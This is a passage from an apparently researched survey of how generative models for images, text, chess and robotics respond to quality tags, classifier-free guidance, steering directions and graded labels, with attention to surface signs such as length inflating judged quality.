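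| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the topic | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Quality of the reply | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

Factors up to 2 had almost no effect. Above that, the topic became steadily more prominent, and the quality of the replies fell by about a tenth. During training each unit was only present, absent or left out, so factors above 1 are probably outside the trained range. This isn't certain, because the model also produces its own signals as it writes, and a larger factor may work partly by outweighing them. The highest factor tested was 6, so the experiment can't show where the trend would end.

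It is easier to make a reply mention a topic more than to make it better. A reply can always mention electrical circuits more often, but a good proof doesn't improve by containing more of whatever good proofs contain. The ratings are also rough. The judge's rating of a topic's presence matched a human's exactly for 60 percent of replies, and two humans matched each other for 54 percent.

### Requests above the top grade

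No study appears to report what a language model does when someone requests a grade above the highest one in its training data. Korbak and colleagues could request only "good", and Cui and colleagues went no higher than "high". Their results show that tags help a model write like the better documents in its training data. Every gain they report came from requesting a grade that many training documents carried, and requesting a grade below the top one often worked best.

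A grade also covers a range of quality. A document that barely earned a 5 has the same tag as the best document in the collection, so a request for "high" produces something like the average of the top group. Maia-2 similarly represents all players rated above 2000 with one vector. Because the tag doesn't distinguish the best documents from the rest of the top group, it can't specify quality equal to theirs, let alone higher.

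Cui and colleagues wrote their grades as ordinary words, so someone could easily ask for more by putting "very high" in front of a prompt. The model would have trained vectors for both words, as Gao and colleagues' model did for their invented website names. A sixth special token would have an untrained vector and no meaning. The model might treat "very high" as a stronger form of "high" or as equivalent to it.

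The experiment would closely resemble the one missing in chess. Researchers could discard every document with the top grade, train on the other four grades, and compare the model's answers to requests for "medium-high" and "high" on problems with known answers. The model would have seen the word "high" in ordinary text, but never as a grade. The problems should come from benchmarks that run the code or check the answer. A judge model would be a poor substitute, because the discarded documents are by definition the ones it rated highest, and a model could score well by copying their style.

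## Amplifying the difference between high and low quality

Another way to ask for more than the top grade is to compare a model's output with and without the quality tag, then push the output further in the direction of the difference. For example, DDOM, the program that proposes designs, triples the difference that a requested score makes. The method comes from image generation, and engineers have since used it to control robots.

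### The formula and its target

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained diffusion models on labelled photographs but hid the label from the network for a share of the training examples. One network thus learned to work both with the label and without it. At every step of generation, the program runs the network both ways and combines the results:

guided output = output without label + w × (output with label − output without label).

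The factor w is the guidance scale. At 0 the program ignores the label, at 1 it uses the label in the ordinary way, and above 1 it amplifies the label's effect. (Ho and Salimans start counting at ordinary use, so their 0.3 is 1.3 on this scale.)

The network's output at each step shows which way to change the image so that it becomes more like the training data. Mathematically, it estimates the slope of log p(x), or of log p(x|c) when the network has the label c. Putting these slopes into the formula gives

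slope of log p(x) + w × (slope of log p(x|c) − slope of log p(x)) = slope of [w log p(x|c) + (1 − w) log p(x)].

The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w), so guidance aims at a density proportional to that product. By Bayes' rule, the same density is proportional to

p(x) p(c|x)^w.

For a whole number w, p(c|x)^w is the probability that w independent judges would all give x the label c. If one image has a 90 percent chance of the label "high quality" and another has 60 percent, ordinary conditioning (w = 1) weights the better image 1.5 times as heavily as the other, and a scale of w = 5 weights it about 7.6 times as heavily.

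Suppose a single number x describes each image. All the images together follow N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the labelled images follow N(1,1). The exponent of the guided density is then

−[w(x − 1)² + (1 − w)x²]/2 = −(x − w)²/2 + a constant,

which is the bell curve N(w,1). Raising the scale moves the centre of the output along with it. At a scale of 3, half of the output lies above 3, where only 2.3 percent of the labelled images and 0.13 percent of all images are.

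The example can't hold for every x, though, because p(c|x) is a probability and can't exceed 1. Here it equals p(c) e^(x − 1/2), so if a tenth of the images carry the label, it reaches 1 at x = 2.8. Suppose it stays at 1 for larger x. The peak of the guided density then equals the guidance scale until both reach 2.8, and stays at 2.8 for every higher scale. So with exact densities guidance saturates, because there is nothing left to amplify once every image carries the label. The target is also zero wherever there are no data, because it includes the factor p(x).

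### Why real samplers miss the target

The program applies the formula at every noise-removal step. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) writes the guided density separately for each noise level, using the densities of the noisy data. The steps are consistent with each other only if each guided density equals the final target with that level's noise added, which is not generally true.

It happens to be true for N(0,1) and N(1,1), but not if the labelled images vary half as much, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scale is 3. In that case, when noise makes up half of the variance, the guided density is centred on 1.21. The target with the same noise added is centred on 0.85, so guidance pushes the image too far at that stage.

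A high scale can also amplify errors in the network's outputs. If the outputs with and without the label have independent errors of equal size, a scale of 3 multiplies the error by √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Errors that both outputs share don't grow, since 3 − 2 = 1. Errors are probably largest where training examples are scarce, and a high scale moves the output there. Ho and Salimans add that the combination of two such outputs is generally not the slope of any function, so the sampler may not be following any density.

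### How images change with the scale

Before classifier-free guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered a diffusion model with the gradient of a separate classifier's prediction. Scaling that gradient by more than 1 made individual images more faithful but the whole set less varied. Ho and Salimans wondered whether such images scored well only because the method fooled classifiers, which the standard quality measures also rely on. Classifier-free guidance, their own method, gave the same trade-off without a classifier.

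They generated 50,000 images at each scale and scored them with two measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real ones. Poor images and missing variety both raise it, so lower is better. The Inception score rises when a classifier recognises each image confidently. The table gives results for networks that produce images 64 and 128 pixels wide.

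| Guidance scale | FID, 64 pixels | Inception score, 64 pixels | FID, 128 pixels | Inception score, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary use) | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

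The FID is best at a scale of 1.1 for the small images and 1.3 for the larger ones. At a scale of 2, both networks do worse than with no guidance. A perfect model would have its best FID at exactly 1, because it would then reproduce the real labelled images. The gains at scales slightly above 1 therefore come from correcting the networks' errors, and the network with more errors gained more. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a scale of 1.5 improved the FID of the model DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27.

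The Inception score kept rising up to the highest guidance scale. This is weak evidence of better pictures, since the score is higher for images that a classifier can label confidently, and guidance amplifies much the same property. Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colours, and that at a scale of 4 or 5 their pictures of one dog breed looked much more alike than real photographs do. They warn that this loss of variety could do harm where the data already underrepresent some groups.

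Neither FID nor the Inception score can show that a generated photograph is better than the best real one. FID treats the real images as perfect, and the Inception score doesn't compare individual pictures with them.

Engineers often choose much higher scales than those with the best FID in the table. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) used scales of 6 for diffusion models and 9 for models that build an image one piece at a time, after conversion to the convention used here. The best scale evidently depends on the model and on how its makers judge the results.

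Sethi and colleagues used simple shapes to measure exactly how a model handles requests outside its training data. They trained a model on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, hid the label in 10 percent of cases, and asked for larger circles at guidance scales from 1 to 100. Scales up to 4 increased the largest radius the model could draw reliably from 22 to 24 pixels. At scales of 10 and above, it correctly drew fewer than 10 percent of the sizes outside the training range.

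Models that always saw the label during training already reached 24 pixels without guidance. They were also more accurate outside the range than the guided model was at any scale, so guidance did not extend what this kind of network could do. Sethi and colleagues ran the sweep on a single model, but the result is clear. The formula amplifies the effect of the label "25 pixels", but that doesn't make the network draw a circle of 25 pixels.

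### Guiding part of the way, or away from failure

One remedy for the damage at high guidance scales is to apply guidance only when it helps. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) describes an image generator that starts with almost no guidance and raises the scale as more of the image becomes visible. The generator sets the layout in the early pieces and refines it in later ones, when it has more information.

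*Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026) applies guidance in the early steps of generating a robot's action and switches it off for the last few. By then, the model's outputs with and without the label should agree if the action already fits the label. But if the model has learned no action that fits, the difference can become very large, and guidance would push the action far from anything sensible. Asking for more skill than the data contain creates this situation, so stopping guidance early is a useful safeguard.

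Another remedy is to compare good output with bad output, instead of labelled output with unlabelled output, and steer away from the bad. *Failing Forward* (2026) trained a robot model on 50 successful or corrected attempts at picking up a yellow cube and 50 failed ones, then used what the model had learned about failure to steer its actions away from mistakes. Over 50 trials, this steering raised the same trained model's success rate from 50 to 92 percent. This shows that a model can get much better by avoiding errors present in its data, but the data also contained successful attempts.

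### Guidance for text

The formula also works for a model that predicts the next word. The program takes the logarithm of each word's probability with and without a quality tag, multiplies the difference by w, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For a choice between two options, this gives

guided odds = (odds with tag)^w × (odds without tag)^(1−w).

In the earlier invented example of graded documents, the model was right 60 percent of the time with the top tag and 24 percent without a tag. If the choice is between the right answer and one wrong answer, a guidance scale of 2 raises the 60 percent to 88, and a scale of 3 raises it to 97. The model then outperforms the documents with the top grade without being asked for a higher grade. Low-temperature sampling gives a similar gain, except that guidance favours whatever the tag makes more likely.

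Guidance also amplifies habits that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the tag raises the chance that a program imports an unnecessary library from 5 to 10 percent. A guidance scale of 3 would then raise it to 33 percent. The code models that Cui and colleagues trained lost points at the top grade partly because of such imports, so amplifying the effect of that grade's tag would probably make them worse.

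As with images, the program only approximates its target, because it rescales the probabilities one word at a time without accounting for whether the words chosen so far will lead to a good text.

Contrastive decoding uses the same idea without any tag. It compares a strong language model with a weak one, such as a smaller model trained on similar text, and favours words to which the strong model gives a much higher probability. Suppose the strong model gives a sensible word a probability of 0.6 and the weak model gives it 0.3, a ratio of 2. A nonsense word with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 has a ratio of 100, so it would be chosen instead. The program therefore has to consider only words that are already reasonably likely under the strong model, which also limits how far the output can depart from that model's predictions. If both models give a wrong word the same probability, the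 ratio is 1 and the comparison does not correct the mistake.

### Guiding agents towards better actions

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, worked out what guidance does for an agent that learns from a log of past behaviour. The advantage of an action is the reward that follows it on average, minus the average reward from the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Frans and colleagues consider agents that choose actions with probability proportional to

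usual probability of the action × f(advantage)^w,

where f never falls as the advantage rises. They proved that for any w of at least 0, such an agent earns at least as much on average as the original one. The proof compares the guided agent with the unguided one, so it doesn't imply that a scale of 3 is better than a scale of 2. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

If the label is a goal, f can be the chance that an action leads to it. Suppose an agent usually picks equally between two actions that have a 20 percent and a 40 percent chance of reaching the goal. With ordinary conditioning, the agent picks the better action 67 percent of the time, and with a scale of 3 it does so 89 percent of the time. At very high scales it almost always picks the better action. But guidance can't make the agent pick a third action that it never takes.

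Frans and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks, such as steering a robot through a maze, with a fixed scale of 3 and no value estimates. Compared with the same kind of model at a scale of 1, the success rate rose on 17 tasks, fell slightly on three and stayed the same on four. It rose from 4 to 30 percent for a simple moving point in the largest maze, and from 13 to 37 percent for a robot arm handling a cube using camera images. Success generally rose with the scale, but on some tasks it fell again beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think this happened because the agent moved too far from the behaviour in its data.

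In other experiments, the label indicated only whether an action's advantage was at least zero. In theory, changing the scale should then make no difference, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any power, but Frans and colleagues found that it could still improve performance. This may be because the sampler's approximations depart from the theory. While an action is still partly noise, its final quality is uncertain, so a higher scale pushes the model towards the actions that are most clearly good.

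Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used this kind of label on real robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before it acts. High guidance scales pushed the robot towards the edges of the behaviour it had learned, which could make its movements too aggressive. The team therefore mostly used a scale of 1, with moderate values such as 1.5 to 2.5 where more guidance was useful.

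They asked for better performance mainly by applying the positive label more strictly. In most of the additional training for particular tasks, about 40 percent of the robot's attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 percent. With a stricter label, the request still matches real examples in the training data, but there are fewer of them to learn from.

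The robots also practised, and their new attempts were added to the training data. With this practice, the number of successful espressos and mixed laundry items per hour more than doubled. Because the range of labels rose with the robots' skill, these gains don't show that a model trained on a fixed set of examples can do better than the best of them when asked to.

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested the same kind of label with a fixed set of attempts, which separates the effect of the label from that of further practice. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over eight sets of tests in simulation and measured over 50 attempts per task on the real robot. The paper's method, also called DistAL, labels actions positive based partly on how closely the camera images resemble the original training data.

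| Training | Simulated tests | Removing a pen lid | Unplugging a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.1 | 42 | 46 |
| Further training on successful attempts only | 74.8 | – | – |
| Label based on success or failure | 77.2 | 48 | 72 |
| Label from DistAL | 78.4 | 52 | 87 |

Training on successes alone did not help, so the label's contrast between good and bad actions probably accounts for the gains. But either label lowered the success rate from 77.8 to 64.0 percent when the objects were arranged differently, and the rate fell by about 11 points when the instructions were worded differently. O'Mahoney and Havoutis think the label helped the robot recover when the scene looked unfamiliar, but hurt its performance when the scene looked familiar and the right action had changed.

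They did not vary the guidance strength, but *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) did, for three methods that steer a trained robot with value estimates. One gave no consistent gain at any strength and sometimes made the robot worse. Another worked best at a middle strength, but its results fluctuated between strengths. The third, which trains a separate guidance network in advance, improved on the original model at every strength tested. On a real robot, it succeeded 16 percentage points more often than guidance computed directly from the value estimates, whose strength would have needed tuning on that robot.

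### A skill direction inside a chess model

Guidance changes a model's output, but one can also amplify the difference between high and low skill inside the network. Karvonen tried this in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024). Chess-GPT learned from Lichess games and has no rating input. It plays at a rating of about 1500, below the 1690 average of the players in its data.

The 50-million-parameter version of Chess-GPT won 69.6 percent of games against Stockfish's lowest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7 percent when each game began with 20 random moves. The network may have learned only familiar patterns. It may instead have been accurately predicting weak play, since people who open with random moves are probably weak players.

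Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. In ordinary games, it classified 90.5 percent of players correctly. After random openings, it classified 99.4 percent of players as weak.

Karvonen then averaged the network's internal numbers separately over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. This gave a list of 512 numbers for each layer, a direction that points from weak play to strong play. During play, the program multiplied this direction by a chosen factor and added it to the network's internal numbers. Chess-GPT played 30,000 games in all, and the table gives the percentage it won.

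| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games that began with random openings, adding the direction doubled the smaller network's win rate and multiplied the larger one's by 2.6. The program added the same numbers in every position, so they carried no information about which move was good on a particular board. The network must already have been able to find the better moves. Adding the direction worked like the rating label in Maia-2 and made the network predict a strong player's moves.

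From the normal starting position, the same change added only 3 to 5 points. Karvonen attributes this to the players in the data being better on average than Chess-GPT. In ordinary games the network is already predicting the moves of stronger players, so it has little hidden ability to release.

The random-opening results were well below the 69.6 percent from the normal start. Karvonen couldn't tell whether the network is weaker in such positions or whether a better method would bring out more. A larger factor did not help. When the factor was too small, nothing changed, and when it was too large, Chess-GPT wrote random characters instead of chess moves.

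## Exaggerated surface signs of quality

Anyone can check a chess result or a robot's score, but a grade from a reader or classifier can also reflect surface signs of quality, such as length or bright colour. A model trained on these grades learns to produce the surface signs along with actual quality, so asking for a higher grade changes both. The model can always add words or colour, but its accuracy depends on what it learned in training.

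### One grade, two features

In an invented example, judges grade answers to factual questions from 1 to 5. An answer has 100 words per grade point, and its chance of being right is 50 percent plus 8 percentage points per grade point. A model trains on these answers but knows the facts for only 80 percent of the questions. When someone requests a grade, the model follows the trends in length and accuracy as far as it can.

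| Grade requested | Words | Right answers in the data | Right answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 300 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 500 | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | 800 | – | 80% |

The accuracy trend can't continue to grade 8 for any model, because accuracy would pass 100 percent soon after grade 6. For this model, the trend stops at grade 3.75, which is inside the label range. Asking for grade 8 instead of grade 5 adds 300 words without increasing the number of right answers.

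A judge could still prefer the longer answers. Suppose the judge averages the grade that matches an answer's length and the grade that matches its accuracy. An accuracy of 80 percent corresponds to a grade of 3.75, so answers to a request for 5 get about 4.4 and answers to a request for 8 get about 5.9. The second grade is higher than any in the data, although the model has gained no knowledge.

Exaggerating a surface sign of quality, such as length, can also do harm. If every 100 words carried a 2 percent chance of a false statement, about 10 percent of 500-word answers would contain at least one, compared with about 15 percent of 800-word answers. Similarly, high guidance scales oversaturate pictures.

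### Aesthetic scores and quality tags for images

In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) trained Stability AI's image generator of the same name with several labels besides the prompt, including each image's original height and width. Discarding images with an edge under 256 pixels would have removed 39 percent of their data, and enlarging small images leaves a blur that the model can learn to copy. The size label lets the model learn from small images and still produce sharp ones on request.

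Podell and colleagues generated pictures from the same random seed and changed only the requested size. Requesting a larger size clearly made the pictures look better, although the number of pixels in the output stayed the same. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, requesting 512 by 512 pixels gave an FID of 36.5, against 39.8 for a model trained on the same photographs without size labels (lower is better). The size label controls sharpness, which is one real part of quality, but more sharpness would not fix the faults that Podell and colleagues list, such as malformed hands, garbled writing and a penguin whose hat and gloves have swapped colours.

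SDXL also has an optional second model, the refiner, which reworks the fine detail of a finished picture. Podell and colleagues trained it on high-quality, high-resolution images. When users picked their favourite from four models, they chose SDXL with the refiner 48 percent of the time, SDXL alone 37 percent, and one of two older models the rest of the time.

The SDXL refiner accepts an aesthetic score, the closest thing in SDXL to a quality label. *Using the refiner*, a help page for the image generator Invoke, describes the setting as guiding the output towards images with high scores. A second setting takes a negative score, so guidance can amplify the difference between a high score and a low one. Documentation for the software library Diffusers, shown in a code change on SemanticDiff, attributes the score to section 2.2 of the SDXL paper. That section covers only image size and cropping,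 and Podell and colleagues report no test of the score. They therefore give no evidence on whether pictures keep improving as a user raises the score, or on what happens above the highest score in the training data.

Hobbyists have built quality labels into models more openly. *Pony Diffusion V6*, a version of SDXL retrained on about 2.6 million drawings of characters, uses tags that run from "score_4_up" to "score_9". According to an article by the model's maker on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, people rated some pictures from 1 to 5. A small model learned to predict those ratings from the output of CLIP, a network that represents images as lists of numbers. The small model then rated every picture, and the highest-rated ones got "score_9" in their captions. The model card says the ranking follows the maker's personal preferences.

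The card recommends beginning a prompt with all six tags, from "score_9" down to "score_4_up". The top tag alone has a much weaker effect, which the card attributes to a training mistake that the maker noticed too late to fix. The model evidently learned the whole string as a single cue rather than a scale with 9 at the top, so "score_10" would probably not signal higher quality than "score_9". The card does not mention a "score_10" tag.

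Newer models still use the same scheme. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an anime-style image generator trained on 337,000 illustrations, each tagged "masterpiece", "good score", "bad score" or "worse score". The tags are based on community scores and the number of people who marked a picture as a favourite. Popularity depends on the subject as well as the drawing, so asking for a "masterpiece" probably also makes popular subjects more likely. Like the top grade for documents, the "masterpiece" tag covers a wide range of quality.

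General-purpose image models have moved towards prompts written in ordinary sentences. *Lens* (2026) includes rules for rewriting a user's prompt before the model sees it, including turning a list of tags into a description. The rules preserve tags that specify what the picture should show, such as the number of people, hair colour and camera angle. For realistic portraits, they forbid making people more beautiful than the user asked for.

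### What happens when a score rises too far

A quality tag can change a model's output only as far as its training allows. Researchers have produced larger changes by optimising pictures directly for an aesthetic score. This method differs from conditioning on a label, but it shows which features a scorer rewards when nothing limits them.

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a test on pictures of animals. The test repeatedly adjusted the internal numbers from which an image generator makes a picture, to raise the picture's aesthetic score. That score rose, but scores from ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not used in the optimisation, steadily fell, and the animals developed cartoon-like flaws. Adding a penalty that kept the numbers statistically similar to ordinary random noise, and so kept the generator close to what it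 had learned, prevented the damage and gave the best results on all the measures.

Two sets of pictures can have equally high scores but differ in variety. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared several training methods after each had raised the score by the same amount. The pictures from two earlier methods drifted towards the same style, background and sunlight, while those from the paper's own method remained more varied.

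Scorers favour particular styles. LAION Aesthetics, which developers often use to select training images, strongly favours pictures of women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures, according to a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025). The announcement of BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a model from Black Forest Labs, presents it as a way to overcome the oversaturated "AI look", and its makers chose a distinctive aesthetic over a general score.

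Viewers can disagree about whether a feature is only a surface sign of quality. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training a model on ImageReward led to vivid colours, high contrast and finer detail, and it counts this as better agreement with human taste. Some flaws, such as structural faults, are easier to agree on. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing scorers did not penalise structural faults in some pictures, so the researchers trained another scorer to detect them.

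Control over a score is weak evidence of control over quality. *Adding Conditional Control to Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked a model for pictures with an aesthetic score of at least 5.7 that also compress into small files, a combination the original model rarely produced. More than 90 percent of the results met both conditions. But a small network on top of CLIP, trained on over 400,000 human ratings, determined which pictures met the aesthetic condition.

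### Requesting helpful answers at a grade

Developers have trained chatbots with numerical quality labels since 2023. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started with about 49,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project whose members rated each answer for quality, helpfulness, humour, toxicity and other attributes. They converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9, trained a model to predict them from an answer, and used that model to grade more conversations. They then trained a chatbot to produce each answer from the question and the answer's grades, written as text such as "quality:6" and "humor:9".

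In their tests, Dong and colleagues requested 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. They did not try a quality above 9. The grades are text, so anyone could type "quality:12", but a model that reads numbers one digit at a time would process the 1 first, which is close to the bottom of the scale.

The 43-billion-parameter model wrote 1,906 characters per answer on average, against 1,193 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5. GPT-4, judging answers to 80 questions, preferred this model's to ChatGPT's at a rate equivalent to 66 percent. For twelve volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer, the rate was 59 percent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, but conclude from the small difference between the two rates that GPT-4's bias is slight.

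Their own figures give more reason for concern. Of the eight models they compared, all except ChatGPT rank in exactly the same order by average answer length as by the Elo rating computed from GPT-4's judgements. This doesn't prove that length caused the ratings, because better models may simply write more. ChatGPT's answers were the second shortest on average, but it came fourth, so a model could do well without long answers. The volunteers' judgements don't settle the question either, because readers who don't know which model wrote an answer can still see how long it is.

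Dong and colleagues measured how two of the other attributes respond to the requested grade. For toxicity, they took 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour and scored the replies with the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that had not been used in the labelling. As the requested toxicity rose from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, the average score rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, with each step adding less than the one before. So even a feature of tone, which a model can easily exaggerate, may level off near the top of the range.

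When someone asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a long list of activities at low humour grades. At a grade of 6, it added a joke at the end. At 9, the top grade, it replied "By spending it with you, of course!", a joke that didn't suggest anything to do.

### Separate labels for length and correctness

One remedy is to grade the surface signs separately. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (length and detail). Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity. A chatbot trained on both labels can learn to recognize length without treating it as part of correctness.

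They trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on Open Assistant conversations with these labels and some of the older ones, then asked it for a score of 4 on every HelpSteer attribute, including verbosity. The table compares it with Meta's own chatbot and with the same model trained without labels. MT Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers among several options.

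| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| Trained with labels | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 |

The labels nearly doubled the length of the answers, so the MT Bench score alone would be hard to interpret. The TruthfulQA score is better evidence of real improvement, because the model only chooses among given options and can't gain from writing more. Meta's Llama 2 Chat wrote the longest answers and did worse than the labelled model on both tests. Wang and colleagues also had twelve volunteers rank answers blind, and the labelled model beat Llama 2 Chat 57.5 percent of the time.

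The same researchers then varied the requested grades for only the two stylistic labels, verbosity and complexity. Requesting more verbosity increased the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Requesting more complexity had a much smaller effect, raising the reading level from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades. They did not test whether requesting more correctness makes answers more correct.

Wang and colleagues removed one label at a time from training. Without the correctness label, the MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.92, while the reading level rose from 8.7 to 9.0. They warn that such a model can sound sophisticated without being well grounded in fact. Without the helpfulness label, the TruthfulQA score rose slightly, from 0.561 to 0.575. The largest drop in that score, to 0.522, came from removing the verbosity label. This would be expected if a separate label for length keeps length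 out of the other labels, although differences this small between single training runs could be due to chance.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a later collection in the same line of work, showed that the highest grade isn't always the best one to request for the two stylistic labels, verbosity and complexity. Its answers came from stronger models and were three times as long as those in the first collection, and their verbosity had almost no correlation with their helpfulness (0.06). Requesting 4 for verbosity and complexity, as before, now gave worse answers than requesting 2, the average verbosity in the new data. The researchers therefore requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for the other two.

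They trained Llama 3 70B on Open Assistant conversations and on Daring Anteater, a collection written mostly by a strong language model. In the table, AlpacaEval refers to the version that penalises excess length, and Arena Hard consists mostly of difficult coding problems. The last row shows results after two extra rounds of training, which push the model's answers closer to the requested grades, as judged by a separate grading model.

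| Training | MT Bench | Characters | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant, no labels | 6.75 | 676 | 0.514 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Open Assistant, labels | 7.44 | 1,001 | 0.571 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Daring Anteater, no labels | 7.96 | 1,514 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Daring Anteater, labels | 8.17 | 1,444 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| Daring Anteater, labels, two extra rounds | 8.28 | 1,472 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

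Open Assistant's answers vary widely in quality, and there the labels improved every measure, including those that longer answers can't inflate. On Daring Anteater, whose answers are mostly good, the labels improved only the MT Bench score. The other three scores fell slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. The researchers had used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, which tends to inflate that score. As with document tags, the labels helped much less when the data were already good.

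Other groups have tried similar methods. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) steered a Llama 3 model towards helpful answers and towards complex ones. Helpfulness rose by 9.6 percent over the baseline and complexity by 21.6 percent, which fits the idea that style is easier to change, although the two percentages measure different things. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested its own version of SteerLM. The answers drifted far from those of the starting model and had a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned them low probability. This version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, which may explain the result. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) put several desired reward values into the prompt and used the method for both text and images. As late as November 2026,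 Castillo and colleagues included a SteerLM-style list of graded attributes among the methods they compared with their own.

### Telling improvement from caricature

The first safeguard is to check quality with a measure that was not used to produce the labels. The best checks have a right answer, such as TruthfulQA's options or whether a program runs or crashes. For images, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* used prompts such as "Four wolves in the park", where anyone can count the wolves. A second scorer is a weaker check because it may share the first one's biases. *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023) found that three automatic measures of image quality gave scores that depended on a picture's style, which a measure of quality should ignore.

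An independent measure can also miss a real improvement. People clearly preferred SDXL to its two predecessors, but its FID was the worst of the three. Podell and colleagues concluded that standard scores such as FID do not suit models like SDXL, and that people should judge these models instead.

The second safeguard is to hold length and style constant. In the invented example, cutting every answer to 500 words would remove the apparent gain, because the judge would give the requests for grade 5 and grade 8 the same score. With separate labels, researchers can raise the requested correctness while leaving verbosity at 2. However, a length label doesn't show whether the extra words are useful. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) rate an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from insightful detail. For pictures, Yuan and colleagues fixed all the randomness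 while raising the requested score, so that successive pictures kept a similar layout and the effect of the request was easier to see. Researchers could also equalise the pictures' colour and contrast before judges compare them.

*HelpSteer2* comes closest to having both an independent measure of quality and a control for style, using TruthfulQA as the independent check and AlpacaEval to control for length. Dong and colleagues used independent judges and reported lengths but did not adjust for them. The aesthetic-score experiment on animals used independent scorers but did not control for style.

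Human judges in these studies compared models with one another, not with the best examples the models had learned from, so the results can't show whether a model surpasses the best volunteer answer in Open Assistant. To test that, researchers could set aside some questions whose answers received the top grade, train on the rest of the data, and then request the top grade and higher ones for the questions they set aside. Experts would compare each generated answer with the human one, at similar length and without knowing which was which. With 400 such pairs, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a model that wins 60 percent of the time.

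## Asking a language model in words for work better than any human's

A user can ask a language model for quality in an ordinary sentence. If a prompt begins "The following proof is by the world's best mathematician", or opens a chess record with a header rating White at 2900, the model will continue the text. Unlike a grade tag, which can't go above the top grade, a sentence can just as easily describe a mathematician better than any in history.

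### Predicting a person who doesn't exist

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about the view that a model trained to predict the next word can match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that if the network is good enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the network may be able to work out how they would behave. When Patel asked where it would get that insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

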